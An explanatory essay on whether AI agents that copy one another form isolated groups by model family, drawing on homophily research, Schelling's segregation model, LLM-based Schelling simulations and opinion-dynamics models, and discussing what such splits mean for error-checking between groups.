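# Whether AI agents that copy one another split into isolated groups, and what that does to error-checking between groups

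## What homophily, imitation and isolated groups are

Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to be connected more often than they would be by chance. Imitation is adopting someone else's answer, opinion or strategy. Sociologists have studied both in people since the 1920s, mostly among schoolchildren, friends, spouses and colleagues. In some mathematical models, the two together split one population into groups that barely talk to each other. Programs built on large language models now exchange messages in large numbers, and whether they split in the same way is an open question.

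Suppose ten such programs work through a list of questions, five running on one developer's model and five on another's. Each gives an answer, looks at the answers of the agents it consults, and may change its own. From time to time it may also replace one of the agents it consults with another. After many rounds, the ten may form a single group, in which every answer can reach every agent directly or through one other agent, or they may form two groups of five. If five agents have settled on the same wrong answer, an agent that got the question right is within reach in the single group, but in the split population the agents that could correct the mistake may never see it.

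### Agents, model families and what agents copy

An AI agent is a program, here usually driven by a large language model, that takes in messages, keeps some memory and acts. In *Let There Be Claws*, an analysis of the agent forum Moltbook, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) require goal-directed action, which excludes chatbots that only respond to prompts. A model family is a developer's line of models, such as Claude, GPT or Llama, whose members share much of their training. Two agents from one family can have different names, instructions and memories and still make correlated errors, which means they get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

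An agent can copy another agent's output, opinion or strategy. It copies an output when it writes "1847" because its neighbour wrote "1847", and the effect may end with that question. An opinion is a position that the agent carries in memory into later conversations. A strategy is a rule for acting, such as "cooperate until the other side cheats" or "look up the source before answering". Copying a wrong output repeats one mistake, while copying a flawed strategy can produce the same kind of mistake on every later question.

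### Where homophily comes from

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed the research on people and found homophily in ties as strong as marriage and as weak as appearing together in public. It divides homophily into baseline homophily, which is the similarity that the make-up of the pool of possible contacts produces regardless of anyone's preferences, and inbreeding homophily, which is any similarity above that baseline.

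Suppose eight of the ten agents belonged to family A and two to family B, and all of them picked partners at random. Seven of the nine possible partners of an A agent are also A, so on average 78 percent of its ties would be to other A agents. Only one of a B agent's nine possible partners is also B, or 11 percent. The A agents would seem to prefer their own family and the B agents to prefer the other, although none of them had any preference. Similarly, Protestants in the United States marry other Protestants partly because there are so many of them. But group size cannot explain why 80 percent of Jewish marriages were to other Jews, who made up less than 2 percent of the population in the figures that McPherson and colleagues cite.

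Preference is only one source of homophily above the baseline. McPherson and colleagues caution in a footnote that their inbreeding homophily also includes the effect of schools, workplaces and clubs, which bring similar people together before anybody chooses, and the effect of other traits correlated with the one under study. Ties between unlike people also tend to end sooner. Among schoolchildren, for example, friendships across race or sex were more likely to end. Rewiring, which means dropping one tie and forming another, can therefore raise homophily even if agents pick new partners without regard to similarity, as long as they drop the unlike ones first.

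Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship*, tried to measure preference and opportunity separately. They estimated that Asian students valued friendships with other groups 90 percent as much as friendships with other Asians. For Black students, the figure was 55 percent. The chances of meeting were also biased, significantly more so in schools with over 1,000 students. For AI agents, engineers often decide the opportunity, since the software that passes messages determines which agents can consult which others.

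People can end up sorted by a trait that none of them considers. *School choice increases racial segregation even when parents do not care about race* (2022) shows that schools can segregate by race when Black and white parents ignore racial make-up but weigh other attributes of a school differently. AI agents that always consulted whichever partner replied fastest could become sorted by model family in much the same way, if each family ran on its own servers. Mild preferences can also produce strong separation, as they do in Thomas Schelling's model.

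### Choosing alike or growing alike

Two connected agents may give the same answers because they already answered alike and this led them to connect, which researchers call selection. Or the connection may have led them to answer alike, which is called influence or contagion. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observation alone generally cannot distinguish the two when the traits that led to the ties are not measured.

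"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" starts from the old parental question of whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. He might also jump because the two became friends over a shared fondness for roller-coasters, and the same thrill-seeking leads both of them to jump. Or the bridge might be collapsing, making it safer to jump than to stay. The explanation matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because holding Joey back helps to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's jumping would influence Ian.

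In the proof, Joey's behaviour yesterday carries information about his hidden trait. Because friends tend to share the trait, Joey's behaviour also carries information about Ian's trait, which affects what Ian does today. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's present behaviour even if Joey has no effect on him. This remains true if researchers follow the pair for longer or add a third friend.

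Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had proposed a way around the problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly one way, and a lopsided correlation would reveal it. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence on one another, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. The correlation was still lopsided, with a positive difference between the two directions in about 77 percent of the runs, compared with the roughly half expected from a fair test.

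Another of their simulations bears more directly on AI agents. Each individual has a fixed type, and ties mostly join individuals of the same type. A coin flip sets each individual's initial choice between two options. At each step, a randomly picked individual copies a randomly picked neighbour or, in rare cases, makes the opposite choice. After a while choice lines up with type, although type has no effect on choice, and the alignment can reverse within a single run. If AI agents mostly consult their own model family, copying could likewise lead Claude agents to one answer and GPT agents to another from a random start, a difference that an observer would naturally credit to training.

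Observing the same people repeatedly helps to separate selection from influence, but the results still depend on assumptions. McPherson and colleagues report that longitudinal data on teenagers, which became available in the 1970s, showed that friends' similarity in school achievement and marijuana smoking came more from selection than from influence. *The Socialization of Perceived Discrimination in Ethnic Minority Groups* found the opposite for perceptions of discrimination, with students moving towards their in-group friends' perceptions but not choosing friends by them. (The in-group is everyone who shares one's own label or type, and the out-group is everyone else.) The answer evidently depends on the trait. Shalizi and Thomas point out that the most successful models of selection and influence together also rely on a mathematical form fixed in advance and on the assumption that the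 measured traits account for all of the relevant dependence.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, tried to separate selection from influence on Chirper.ai, a site resembling X whose accounts are all chatbots. They estimated selection from the new follow ties that appeared each week, and influence from whether an account's language drifted towards that of the accounts it followed. The site ran its chatbots on several model variants, and a hidden difference between variants could in principle affect both how an agent writes and whom it follows. Anyone with access to an AI agent can start it many times from the same state, assign its partners at random and compare the results, which researchers studying human friendship mostly cannot do.

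### Counting ties in a network of ten

An isolated cluster is a group with many ties inside it and few or none to the rest of the population. Segregation is the extent to which agents interact with similar agents rather than different ones. Bojanowski's *Measures of Network Segregation and Homophily* treats segregation as a property of the whole network and homophily as a tendency of individuals. It adds that segregation can arise without homophily. The parents who ignored race are an example.

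To measure segregation one needs a comparison with chance. Go back to five agents from family A and five from family B, and give them 20 ties: eight among the A agents, eight among the B agents and four across. The share of ties inside the families is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Each tie has two ends, which makes 40 ends, 20 in each family. If the ends paired up at random, an end would meet one from its own family half of the time, so the chance share is 50 percent. The assortativity coefficient r, which Newman (2003), in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed, divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

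r = (share inside − chance share) / (1 − chance share) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A value of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means that no tie crosses between groups. Newman obtained 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study and describes that network as strongly assortative, so 0.6 is high. The excess before division, 0.3 in the example, is the modularity. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) notes that researchers often use modularity to find communities in a network.

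| Ten agents, five from each family | Ties inside families | Ties across | Share inside | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has a tie to every other | 20 | 25 | 44% | −0.11 |
| Ties ignore family | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| The example | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.6 |
| The example after rewiring | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The network in the top row, where every agent talks to every other, scores below zero instead of the expected zero. This happens because the formula allows one end of a tie to pair with another end belonging to the same agent, and no agent consults itself. The formula's baseline is therefore 50 percent of ties inside families, but 20 of the 45 possible pairs, or 44 percent, are inside one. This discrepancy shrinks as populations grow. The example is still segregated, since someone who drew 20 of the 45 pairs at random would get 16 or more inside the families about once in 50,000 draws.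 The bottom row shows how little rewiring it takes to split the agents into two isolated clusters. They only have to replace their four cross-family ties with the four ties still missing inside the families.

How isolated groups appear depends on what counts as a tie. Price and colleagues built two networks of agents on Moltbook, one linking agents that had posted in the same sub-forum and the other linking commenters to the agents whose posts they commented on. They then looked for communities in each. After they removed the weaker ties from the sub-forum network, 35.2 percent of the remaining ties ran between communities. In the comment network 69.6 percent did, so where agents post is a poor guide to whose posts they comment on.

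### Separate groups and divided opinions

Segregation concerns who interacts with whom. Dispersion is how much opinions or answers differ across the population, regardless of who interacts with whom. Polarization is a state in which opinions gather in opposed camps, though Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Polarization* that the word is used for at least nine different things, including dispersion. One measure they suggest for dispersion is the average distance of opinions from the mean.

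A measure of dispersion cannot by itself establish polarization. Suppose each of the ten agents states how probable it thinks some claim is, from 0 to 1. If their answers are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance from the mean is 0.28. The average is also 0.28 if five agents say 0.22 and the other five say 0.78, even though the agents are now split into two camps.

Neither figure shows whether the agents are in contact. If two isolated groups of five all report 0.9, segregation is complete but dispersion is zero. The groups could agree because both are right, or because the two families learned the same falsehood from similar training data. If instead every agent consults every other, and five report 0 and five report 1, dispersion is as high as it can be even though every agent receives the opposing view in every round. Such a population may not stay divided for long, though, if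 the agents copy one another at all. In 1964 Robert Abelson observed that a very broad class of models ends in universal agreement, and wondered what assumptions would produce two camps, as Bramson and colleagues recall.

For one group to correct another's mistake, an outsider has to see the claim (contact), notice the error (detection) and be believed (uptake). Segregation reduces contact. In the example with 20 ties, four connect the families before the rewiring and none do afterward. Detection is less likely if the outsider makes the same errors as the group it is checking, and uptake is less likely if the group discounts answers from agents of another type.

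## Schelling's model: how mild preferences separate fixed types

Two groups can end up living largely apart even if nobody in either group wants that. The economist Thomas Schelling showed how in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a RAND Corporation memorandum, and in the journal article *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He was mainly concerned with Black and white residents of American cities, but his analysis applies to any population that divides into two recognisable groups. He worked by hand, and told readers they could repeat the exercise in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

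### The rules and a small example

Schelling's board has 13 rows and 16 columns. Counters of two types lie scattered over it at random, one to a cell, with 25 to 30 percent of the cells empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters in the eight cells around it, or fewer at the edge of the board. Every counter has a threshold, which is the lowest acceptable share of neighbours of its own type:

share = neighbours of the same type / all neighbours

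Empty cells do not count. A counter whose share is below the threshold is "dissatisfied" and moves to the nearest empty cell where its share would reach the threshold. Distance is the number of cells crossed horizontally and vertically. The rule does not account for other counters' future moves. Moves continue until no counter is dissatisfied or no dissatisfied counter can find an acceptable cell.

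Each board below has 15 cells and holds ten agents, five of type A and five of type B. Dots mark empty cells. The threshold is one half, and the three agents that will move are numbered.

```
Start             After move 1      After move 2      After move 3

A2 .  B1 .  A     A2 .  B1 .  A     .  .  B1 A2 A     .  B1 .  A2 A
B  A1 B  .  A     B  .  B  A1 A     B  .  B  A1 A     B  .  B  A1 A
B  B  .  .  A     B  B  .  .  A     B  B  .  .  A     B  B  .  .  A
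```

At the start only A1 is dissatisfied, because five of its six neighbours are B. It moves to the nearest acceptable cell, two columns to the right, where three of its five neighbours are A. Before this move, A2 had one neighbour of each type, which was just enough to satisfy it. A1's departure leaves A2 with only a B neighbour, so A2 also moves to the right. Its arrival gives B1 a second A neighbour, which lowers B1's share of B neighbours from one half to one third. B1 then moves one cell to the left, where both of its neighbours are B, and everyone is satisfied.

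One dissatisfied agent has caused three moves. A2 left because a neighbour of its own type had gone, and B1 left because one of the other type had arrived. The starting board has 14 pairs of neighbours, six of them mixed, and the final board has 16, two of them mixed. The proportion of same-type pairs has risen from 57 to 88 percent, although every agent would have accepted 50.

### How much separation a given threshold produces

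When counters were placed at random on Schelling's full-sized board, about half of their neighbours were of their own type. Each counter wanted at least half of its neighbours to be like itself, and 43 of the 138 counters were dissatisfied at the start. By the time the moves stopped, the average share of like neighbours was five-sixths for one type and four-fifths for the other. About 40 percent of the counters had no neighbour of the other type, up from about 10 percent. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order from the same start, two-thirds had none. Yet a mixed arrangement would have satisfied everyone. If the types alternate like the colours of a chessboard, each counter away from the edge has exactly four similar neighbours out of eight.

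The result depends heavily on the threshold. When Schelling lowered it to about one third, less than 60 percent of counters' neighbours ended up being similar to them. At thresholds of one half or above, more than 80 percent were. Segregation increased fastest as the threshold rose from about 35 to 50 percent, so the "mild" preference behind the result is closer to an unwillingness to be outnumbered than to a slight preference for one's own kind.

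*The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 variants of the model in computer simulations to test how far segregation depends on the details of the rules. Most variants used neighbourhoods of about 300 cells. Segregation typically began at a threshold between 0.35 and 0.5, but with Schelling's eight-cell neighbourhood it began at about 0.3. Small neighbourhoods are more often lopsided by chance, so more agents are dissatisfied at the start, and each arrival or departure changes a larger share of the neighbourhood.

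Ten of the 54 variants never segregated. In another 20, segregation appeared as the threshold rose but disappeared at higher thresholds, because almost no cell was good enough. Depending on the variant, the agents either stayed where they were or kept moving without settling. When Boke and colleagues let agents move to a cell that was better but still not good enough, high thresholds produced segregation again.

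Schelling also varied the preferences and the sizes of the groups. In one run, each counter needed three similar neighbours among the eight surrounding cells, regardless of whether the other cells held the opposite type or were empty. Similar neighbours still made up just over 75 percent of all neighbours, so a preference for some similar neighbours separated the types about as much as a preference not to be outnumbered. In another run, one type outnumbered the other two to one, and counters of both types needed about 35 percent of their neighbours to be similar. The smaller group began with about one similar neighbour for every two different ones and ended with two similar neighbours for every different one.

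In a related model, Junfu Zhang's *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (2011) finds that neighbourhoods are completely segregated almost all of the time, even though every agent prefers a mixed one. Schelling did get integrated patterns when he set an upper limit on similar neighbours as well as a lower one, but reaching them took many more moves.

### A possible cause, not a diagnosis

The model proves that preferences of this strength are enough to produce segregation under its rules. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) calls it a counter-example to the idea that observed segregation must be due to strong racial prejudice, and reports that it influenced local policy in Chicago, turning attention away from prejudice as a cause. A counter-example can't justify that shift. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) warns against this step from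 showing that preferences alone could segregate a city to concluding that they do.

Schelling left out two other processes that separate people, organised exclusion and sorting by income, and wrote that his own subject might rank third in social concern. He also denied that people's motives can usually be inferred from the resulting pattern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American racial segregation.

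Checkerboard models of social groups predate Schelling. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces the idea to James Sakoda, a social psychologist whose 1949 dissertation contained an early version. Sakoda published a fuller model in 1971, one issue before Schelling's article in the same journal. Each of his agents has one attitude towards its own group and one towards the other, and each attitude can be positive, neutral or negative. The agent adds these up over everyone on the board, giving less weight to those further away, and moves to the best position within reach. Sharply separated clusters formed even when agents disliked the other group but were indifferent to their own. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, with some qualifications, a special case of Sakoda's, which can also represent groups that attract each other or cases where only one group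 is attracted to the other.

### Types that never change

In Schelling's model, "everyone's membership is permanent and recognizable". An agent can change its neighbours but not its type, and no agent copies another. The model therefore covers selection but not influence, so it addresses only half of the question about AI agents.

Whether this matters depends on what divides the agents. An agent built on GPT stays a GPT agent whichever partners it consults, so model family comes close to a fixed type. But an agent can change its answer to a question by copying another agent. If the types in the small example were two such answers, A1 could have stayed in its cell and adopted the answer of its five B neighbours. A2 would then have faced two B neighbours and might have switched too, in which case the left side of the board would have agreed without any agent moving. Copying can remove the difference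 that would have driven agents apart, but in models where agents also choose whom to copy, it can deepen the division.

Total isolation is also harder on a board than in a network. The cells' positions are fixed, so two large clusters usually touch somewhere, as they do in the example. Boke and colleagues found that at higher thresholds the empty cells gathered between the clusters and acted as a buffer. AI agents that choose their contacts don't need a buffer, because they can stop consulting one another.

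### Language models in place of the rule

Researchers have recently used language models for parts of Schelling's rule. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, July 2026) made the smallest change. On a 20 by 20 grid with about 320 agents, it used a language model for only one agent, and only to classify that agent's neighbours as similar or different. The model received an instruction that it liked only blue, or only red, and a list of the neighbours' messages, each reading either "Sky is beautiful." or "Fire is beautiful." It then called one of two functions for each neighbour, to count it as similar or as different. Ordinary code did the rest, including deciding whether the agent moved.

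The researchers first tested whether four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family, could do this. The smallest matched sky and fire with the wrong colours, and the next smallest failed when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The two larger versions passed every test. In the full simulation, the share of satisfied agents rose from about 65 percent to nearly 100 percent within 60 steps, with or without the language model, and statistical tests found no difference between the two versions. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the ordinary rule and 8,917 seconds with the language model.

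The unchanged outcome is weak evidence about language models, because one agent in 320 could hardly have changed the average and the model did not control where that agent moved. Blando and colleagues also measured satisfaction rather than segregation, and their threshold of 0.7 is well above a mild preference.

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a September report on a platform for simulating societies, describes a test in which language models decided whether to stay or move. On an artificial grid with a threshold of three-eighths, agents given the same numbers as the classic rule were all satisfied by step 12, much as under the rule itself. A second version described the neighbourhood in words and told agents to consider moving costs and their own patience. These agents moved less readily and took until step 18 to settle, but ended up just as segregated.

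For the platform's larger test, Zhang and colleagues condensed Chicago's 2.65 million residents in the 2010 census into 19,235 simulated households in 781 census tracts. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is the share of either group that would have to change tract for every tract to have the same mix of the two. The index between Black and white residents was 0.835. The researchers moved 15 percent of households at random, which lowered it to 0.716, and then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 decide for each kind of household whether it was content and, if not, where it should go. After 15 steps the index had risen to 0.782, recovering a little over half of its loss. The Hispanic–white index recovered about seven-tenths of its loss.

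Segregation rose only when the prompt included race. In a test on 218 tracts, the Black–white index rose by 0.110 with the normal prompt but fell by 0.033 when the prompt left race out. This doesn't show that the language model supplied the preference, because the researchers had given each kind of household an ideal percentage of neighbours from its own group, based on published studies of people, along with weights for housing cost, schools, safety and other factors. They had also limited how many households could move, and without those limits segregation overshot the census figures. Most households started in their real tracts, so the simulation shows segregation being partly restored in an already segregated city rather than arising from a random start.

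It is also unclear how much the language model added. On the same map, Schelling's rule with a threshold of one half brought the Black–white index to 0.788 when households picked the best neighbouring tract, slightly closer to the census than the language model. The language model did better at matching several groups at once. Two other, more elaborate rules that reached or passed the Black–white figure separated Asian and white residents too much, while the language model almost exactly matched the census value for those groups.

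It is also uncertain whether LLM agents choose as people would. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), which uses another variant of Schelling's model, calls a parallel experiment with human participants a crucial next step.

The Chicago simulation cannot show how AI agents group among themselves, because all 19,235 households run on DeepSeek-V3 and so belong to one model family. A Black household and a white household are two roles that the same model plays, and its answers reflect what the prompt says about each household and what the model learned from text about people. Even strong segregation between these households would not show whether a DeepSeek agent would rather consult another DeepSeek agent than a Claude agent. Testing that requires agents that can tell potential partners apart and choose among them.

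## Models in which agents copy others and choose whom to copy

Imitation by itself pulls a population together. The standard illustration is repeated averaging, a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent holds an opinion in the form of a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim. At every step it replaces the number with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions:

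new opinion of agent i = sum over all agents j of (weight i gives to j) × (opinion of j)

Each agent's weights are fixed and add up to 1. Opinions converge to a single number if every agent can influence every other through a chain of ties and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Without the second condition, two agents that listened only to each other could swap opinions forever. Each new opinion is an average of old ones, so the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. Agents at either extreme eventually listen to someone less extreme, so the range shrinks toward zero.

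Suppose five agents start at 0 and five at 1, and each gives 90 percent of its weight to its own group and 10 percent to the other. The groups are at 0.10 and 0.90 after one step, and at about 0.45 and 0.55 after ten. Less contact would slow agreement but not prevent it. The groups stay apart only if they give each other no weight from the start.

The agreement may have little to do with whether the opinion is correct. In an early three-agent example by John French, one agent listens to nobody, the second listens to the first, and the third listens to both. All three end up with the first agent's opinion, even if it is wrong.

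In 1964, Robert Abelson asked what one would have to assume to get two camps. Researchers have since proposed several answers, most of which assume that agents are selective about whom they copy.

### Listening only to similar opinions

In models of bounded confidence, agents ignore opinions that are too far from their own. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues draw two agents at random and compare their opinions. If the opinions differ by no more than a threshold, ε, the agents move towards each other, in the simplest version to the midpoint; otherwise they keep their opinions. In *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) instead move all agents at once, each to the average of its own opinion and all others within ε of it.

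The table follows six agents under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with ε = 0.2.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

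Agents 3 and 4 start close enough to listen to each other, and they do so for three rounds. By the third round, agent 3 is listening to two agents below it and only one above, so it moves down. The reverse is true for agent 4, so it moves up. They are now 0.23 apart, too far to keep listening to each other. If all six agents had averaged everyone's opinions, they would have agreed on 0.5.

The value of ε below which a group splits depends on the version of the model. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, calculated the outcome for very large populations whose opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. The large central group breaks in two when ε falls below about 0.27 under Deffuant's rule and about 0.19 under Hegselmann and Krause's. The six agents in the table split at 0.2 because they are few and unevenly spaced. As a rough rule for Deffuant's version,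 the number of large groups is 1/(2ε) rounded down, so an ε of 0.1 gives about five.

These figures depend on the agents starting evenly spread, which Lorenz notes nearly every study had assumed. If the agents of one model family all started at 0.2 and those of another at 0.8, any ε below 0.6 would separate the two families from the first step.

A few agents that are more open-minded than the rest can prevent a lasting split. Lorenz describes a simulation of Deffuant's model in which 192 agents had a threshold of ε = 0.2 and eight had ε = 0.4. Two big groups dominated at first, as they would have without the eight, but eventually all the agents agreed. Agreement is possible even in a mixture of agents with thresholds of 0.11 and 0.22, although either kind alone would split. However, the final opinion can lie far from the initial average. Lorenz also reports that whoever controls which agents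 meet, and when, can force or prevent agreement over a wide range of thresholds.

Agents in these models keep all their ties. Under Deffuant's rule, agents from different groups meet as often at the end as at the beginning, but neither changes its opinion in response to the other. An outsider with the right answer would still meet the group's members, but they would ignore the correction.

### Axelrod's frozen cultures

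In 1997, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a model that measures similarity across several features at once. As Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues describe it in *Global culture*, agents occupy the sites of a grid. Each agent has F features, and each feature takes one of q possible traits, assigned at random. For an AI agent, the features could be the source it checks first, the programming language it uses and the format of its answers. Each step draws two neighbours, and the chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, one copies the other's trait on a feature where they differ.

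Two neighbours that agree on one feature out of three have a one-in-three chance of interacting. If one copies a trait from the other, the chance rises to two in three, and a second copied trait makes them identical. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact. Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the grid may then contain one culture or many.

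Whether the agents end up with one dominant culture or many small ones depends mainly on the number of possible traits for each feature. With ten features and ten traits for each, about 35 percent of neighbouring pairs have nothing in common at the start. With 50 traits, the figure is about 82 percent. In simulations by Klemm and colleagues with ten features and 2,500 agents, the switch to many small cultures came at about 50 traits.

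Klemm and colleagues then found that repeated small random changes could merge the frozen groups. They took a frozen grid, gave one random feature of one random agent a random new trait, and let copying resume until the grid froze again. Such a change occasionally gives two completely different neighbours something in common, and copying can then start between their groups. After enough repetitions, a single culture covered the whole grid. When they instead replaced all of an agent's features at once, many groups could survive if the number of traits was high enough.

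A further set of simulations introduced random changes while agents were still copying one another. The outcome depended on whether the population had time to absorb one change before the next arrived. Absorbing a change takes roughly N × ln(N) steps for N agents, or about 20,000 steps for 2,500 agents. Rarer changes led to a single culture that was replaced from time to time, while more frequent changes accumulated and kept the population diverse. Because larger populations take longer to absorb a change, the same rate of random change can unify a small population and leave a very large one divided.

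More surprisingly, Klemm and colleagues found that the preference for similar partners did not matter in a version with random changes. When agents copied their neighbours regardless of similarity, the size of the largest group depended on population size and the rate of change in the same way as before. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so populations of AI agents are unlikely to be free of such changes. Axelrod's mechanism is therefore a weak reason to expect lasting groups among them, at least as long as their ties stay fixed.

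### Copy the neighbour or replace it

A model published in 2006 lets the ties change too. Holme and Newman, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, start with a random network and random opinions, and repeat these steps:

1. Pick an agent at random. If it has no ties, do nothing.
2. With probability φ, pick one of the agent's ties at random and move the other end to a random agent that shares its opinion.
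3. Otherwise, have the agent adopt the opinion of a random neighbour.

In a hypothetical network, six agents are numbered 1 to 6 around a ring, and each is tied to the two next to it. Agents 1 and 3 answer "yes" to a question and the others answer "no".

| Step | Event | Agents answering "yes" | Agents answering "no" | Ties between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 6–1 |
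| 1 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 3–4, 6–1 |
| 2 | Agent 3 replaces agent 4 with agent 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6–1 |
| 3 | Agent 6 replaces agent 1 with agent 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | None |

After three steps there are two isolated triangles, and no agent's answer can change again. If agent 6 had copied agent 1 in step 3 instead of replacing its tie to agent 1, the only remaining tie between agents with different answers would have been the one between agents 5 and 6. If agent 5 had then copied agent 6, and agent 4 had copied agent 5, all six would have answered "yes" in a single connected network. Once agent 6 and its tie to agent 1 had been drawn, the choice between copying and replacing depended only on φ.

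Every run of the model ends with no ties between agents that disagree, so if more than one opinion survives, the groups holding different opinions are completely cut off from one another. The size of these groups depends on how often agents rewire their ties. Holme and Newman studied populations with an average of four ties per agent and ten agents per opinion, for example 3,200 agents with 320 opinions. They found a critical rewiring probability of 0.458 ± 0.008. The population broke up into many small groups above this value, while below it one group took in a large share of the population and the other groups were small. Near the critical value, a slight change in how often agents rewire can therefore determine whether most of them share one opinion or hold a wide variety.

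The 0.458 threshold shifts with the number of ties and the number of agents per opinion, so it is not a general tipping point. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (a 2007 review) notes that the sharp threshold requires many opinions and depends on how the population starts. *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs* (2015) proves similar results for networks in which each agent has ties to a sizeable share of the others, but does not establish a sharp threshold. A small team of AI agents that nearly all consult one another is closer to these dense networks.

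Many questions put to AI agents have only two plausible answers. At least half of the agents then hold the same answer, and the important quantity is the size of the other group. In *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions*, Shi, Mucha and Durrett (2013) report that when agents rewire their links to others who agree with them, the minority keeps roughly its initial share if the rewiring probability is above a critical value and almost disappears if it is below.

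Shi and colleagues focused on a variant in which an agent drops a neighbour it disagrees with and picks the replacement at random from the whole population. With four ties per agent and two equally common opinions, the critical rewiring probability rises to about 0.74. Below it, one opinion comes to dominate, but the other survives. At a rewiring probability of 0.5, about 12 percent of agents end up with the minority opinion and no ties to the majority. Agents that keep dropping neighbours they disagree with can therefore become isolated by opinion even if they never look for like-minded partners.

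### When the groups last

*Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (Centola, González-Avella and colleagues, 2007) adds rewiring to Axelrod's model. Agents still copy traits, but an agent that shares no traits with a neighbour drops that tie and forms a new one with a random agent.

Rewiring appears to make a split less likely. With ten features and 10,000 agents, many cultures survived on a fixed grid once there were more than about 60 possible traits per feature. When agents could rewire, the threshold was about 1,000. An agent on the grid can't replace a neighbour with whom it has nothing in common, whereas an agent that can rewire may find a partner with whom it shares something, and copying continues through the new tie.

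Once groups formed, however, they were far more durable with rewiring than on a fixed grid. Centola and colleagues ran both versions with 1,024 agents, three features and 100 traits, and added rare random changes. On the fixed grid, the many cultures collapsed into one, as Klemm and colleagues had found. With rewiring, the groups kept their members for the whole run. A new trait sometimes spread through a group and changed its culture, but it could not spread further because no ties were left between groups.

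These groups last because agents replace a partner only when the two have nothing in common, and members of a settled group agree on everything. To break a tie, random changes would have to alter every feature of an agent before its neighbours either copied the new traits or passed the old ones back. For ten features and 10,000 agents, Centola and colleagues put the chance of this happening below one in 10⁴⁰.

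With far more traits, above about 20,000 in the larger population, the agents had so little in common that many kept dropping ties and forming new ones indefinitely.

The middle case is the troubling one for error-checking, because a group can keep changing its answers, and even replace one mistake with another, without any contact with other groups. This result depends on the model's assumption that traits change at random but contented agents never receive new partners. An operator of AI agents could easily break that assumption by reassigning partners from time to time. This would put separate groups in contact, and copying could begin again wherever two new partners shared at least one trait.

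### Copying what pays

The agents described so far copy a neighbour because it is there or because it is similar. Agents that copy strategies usually do so because the neighbour is doing better. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of copying. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes agents in this field as finding better strategies by trial and error instead of working out the best one in advance. Strategies then spread from agents that earn more to agents that earn less. This also changes the rewards, because what a strategy earns depends on what the other agents are doing.

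In Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues' *Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics* (2019), each agent plays a game with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. It then moves partway towards the strategies of the neighbours that earned more, giving most weight to those that out-earned it by the most. On a fixed network, all agents converge to one strategy if the pattern of who out-earns whom stops changing, connects all the agents and has only one agent that no neighbour out-earns.

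Agents that copy the highest earner may all end up worse off. Griffin and colleagues consider the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector that meets a cooperator earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. If every agent plays every other, the agent that defects most earns most, and the rest move towards its strategy. A single defector in a population of cooperators gradually turns them all into defectors, and each agent's earnings per tie fall from 2 to 1.

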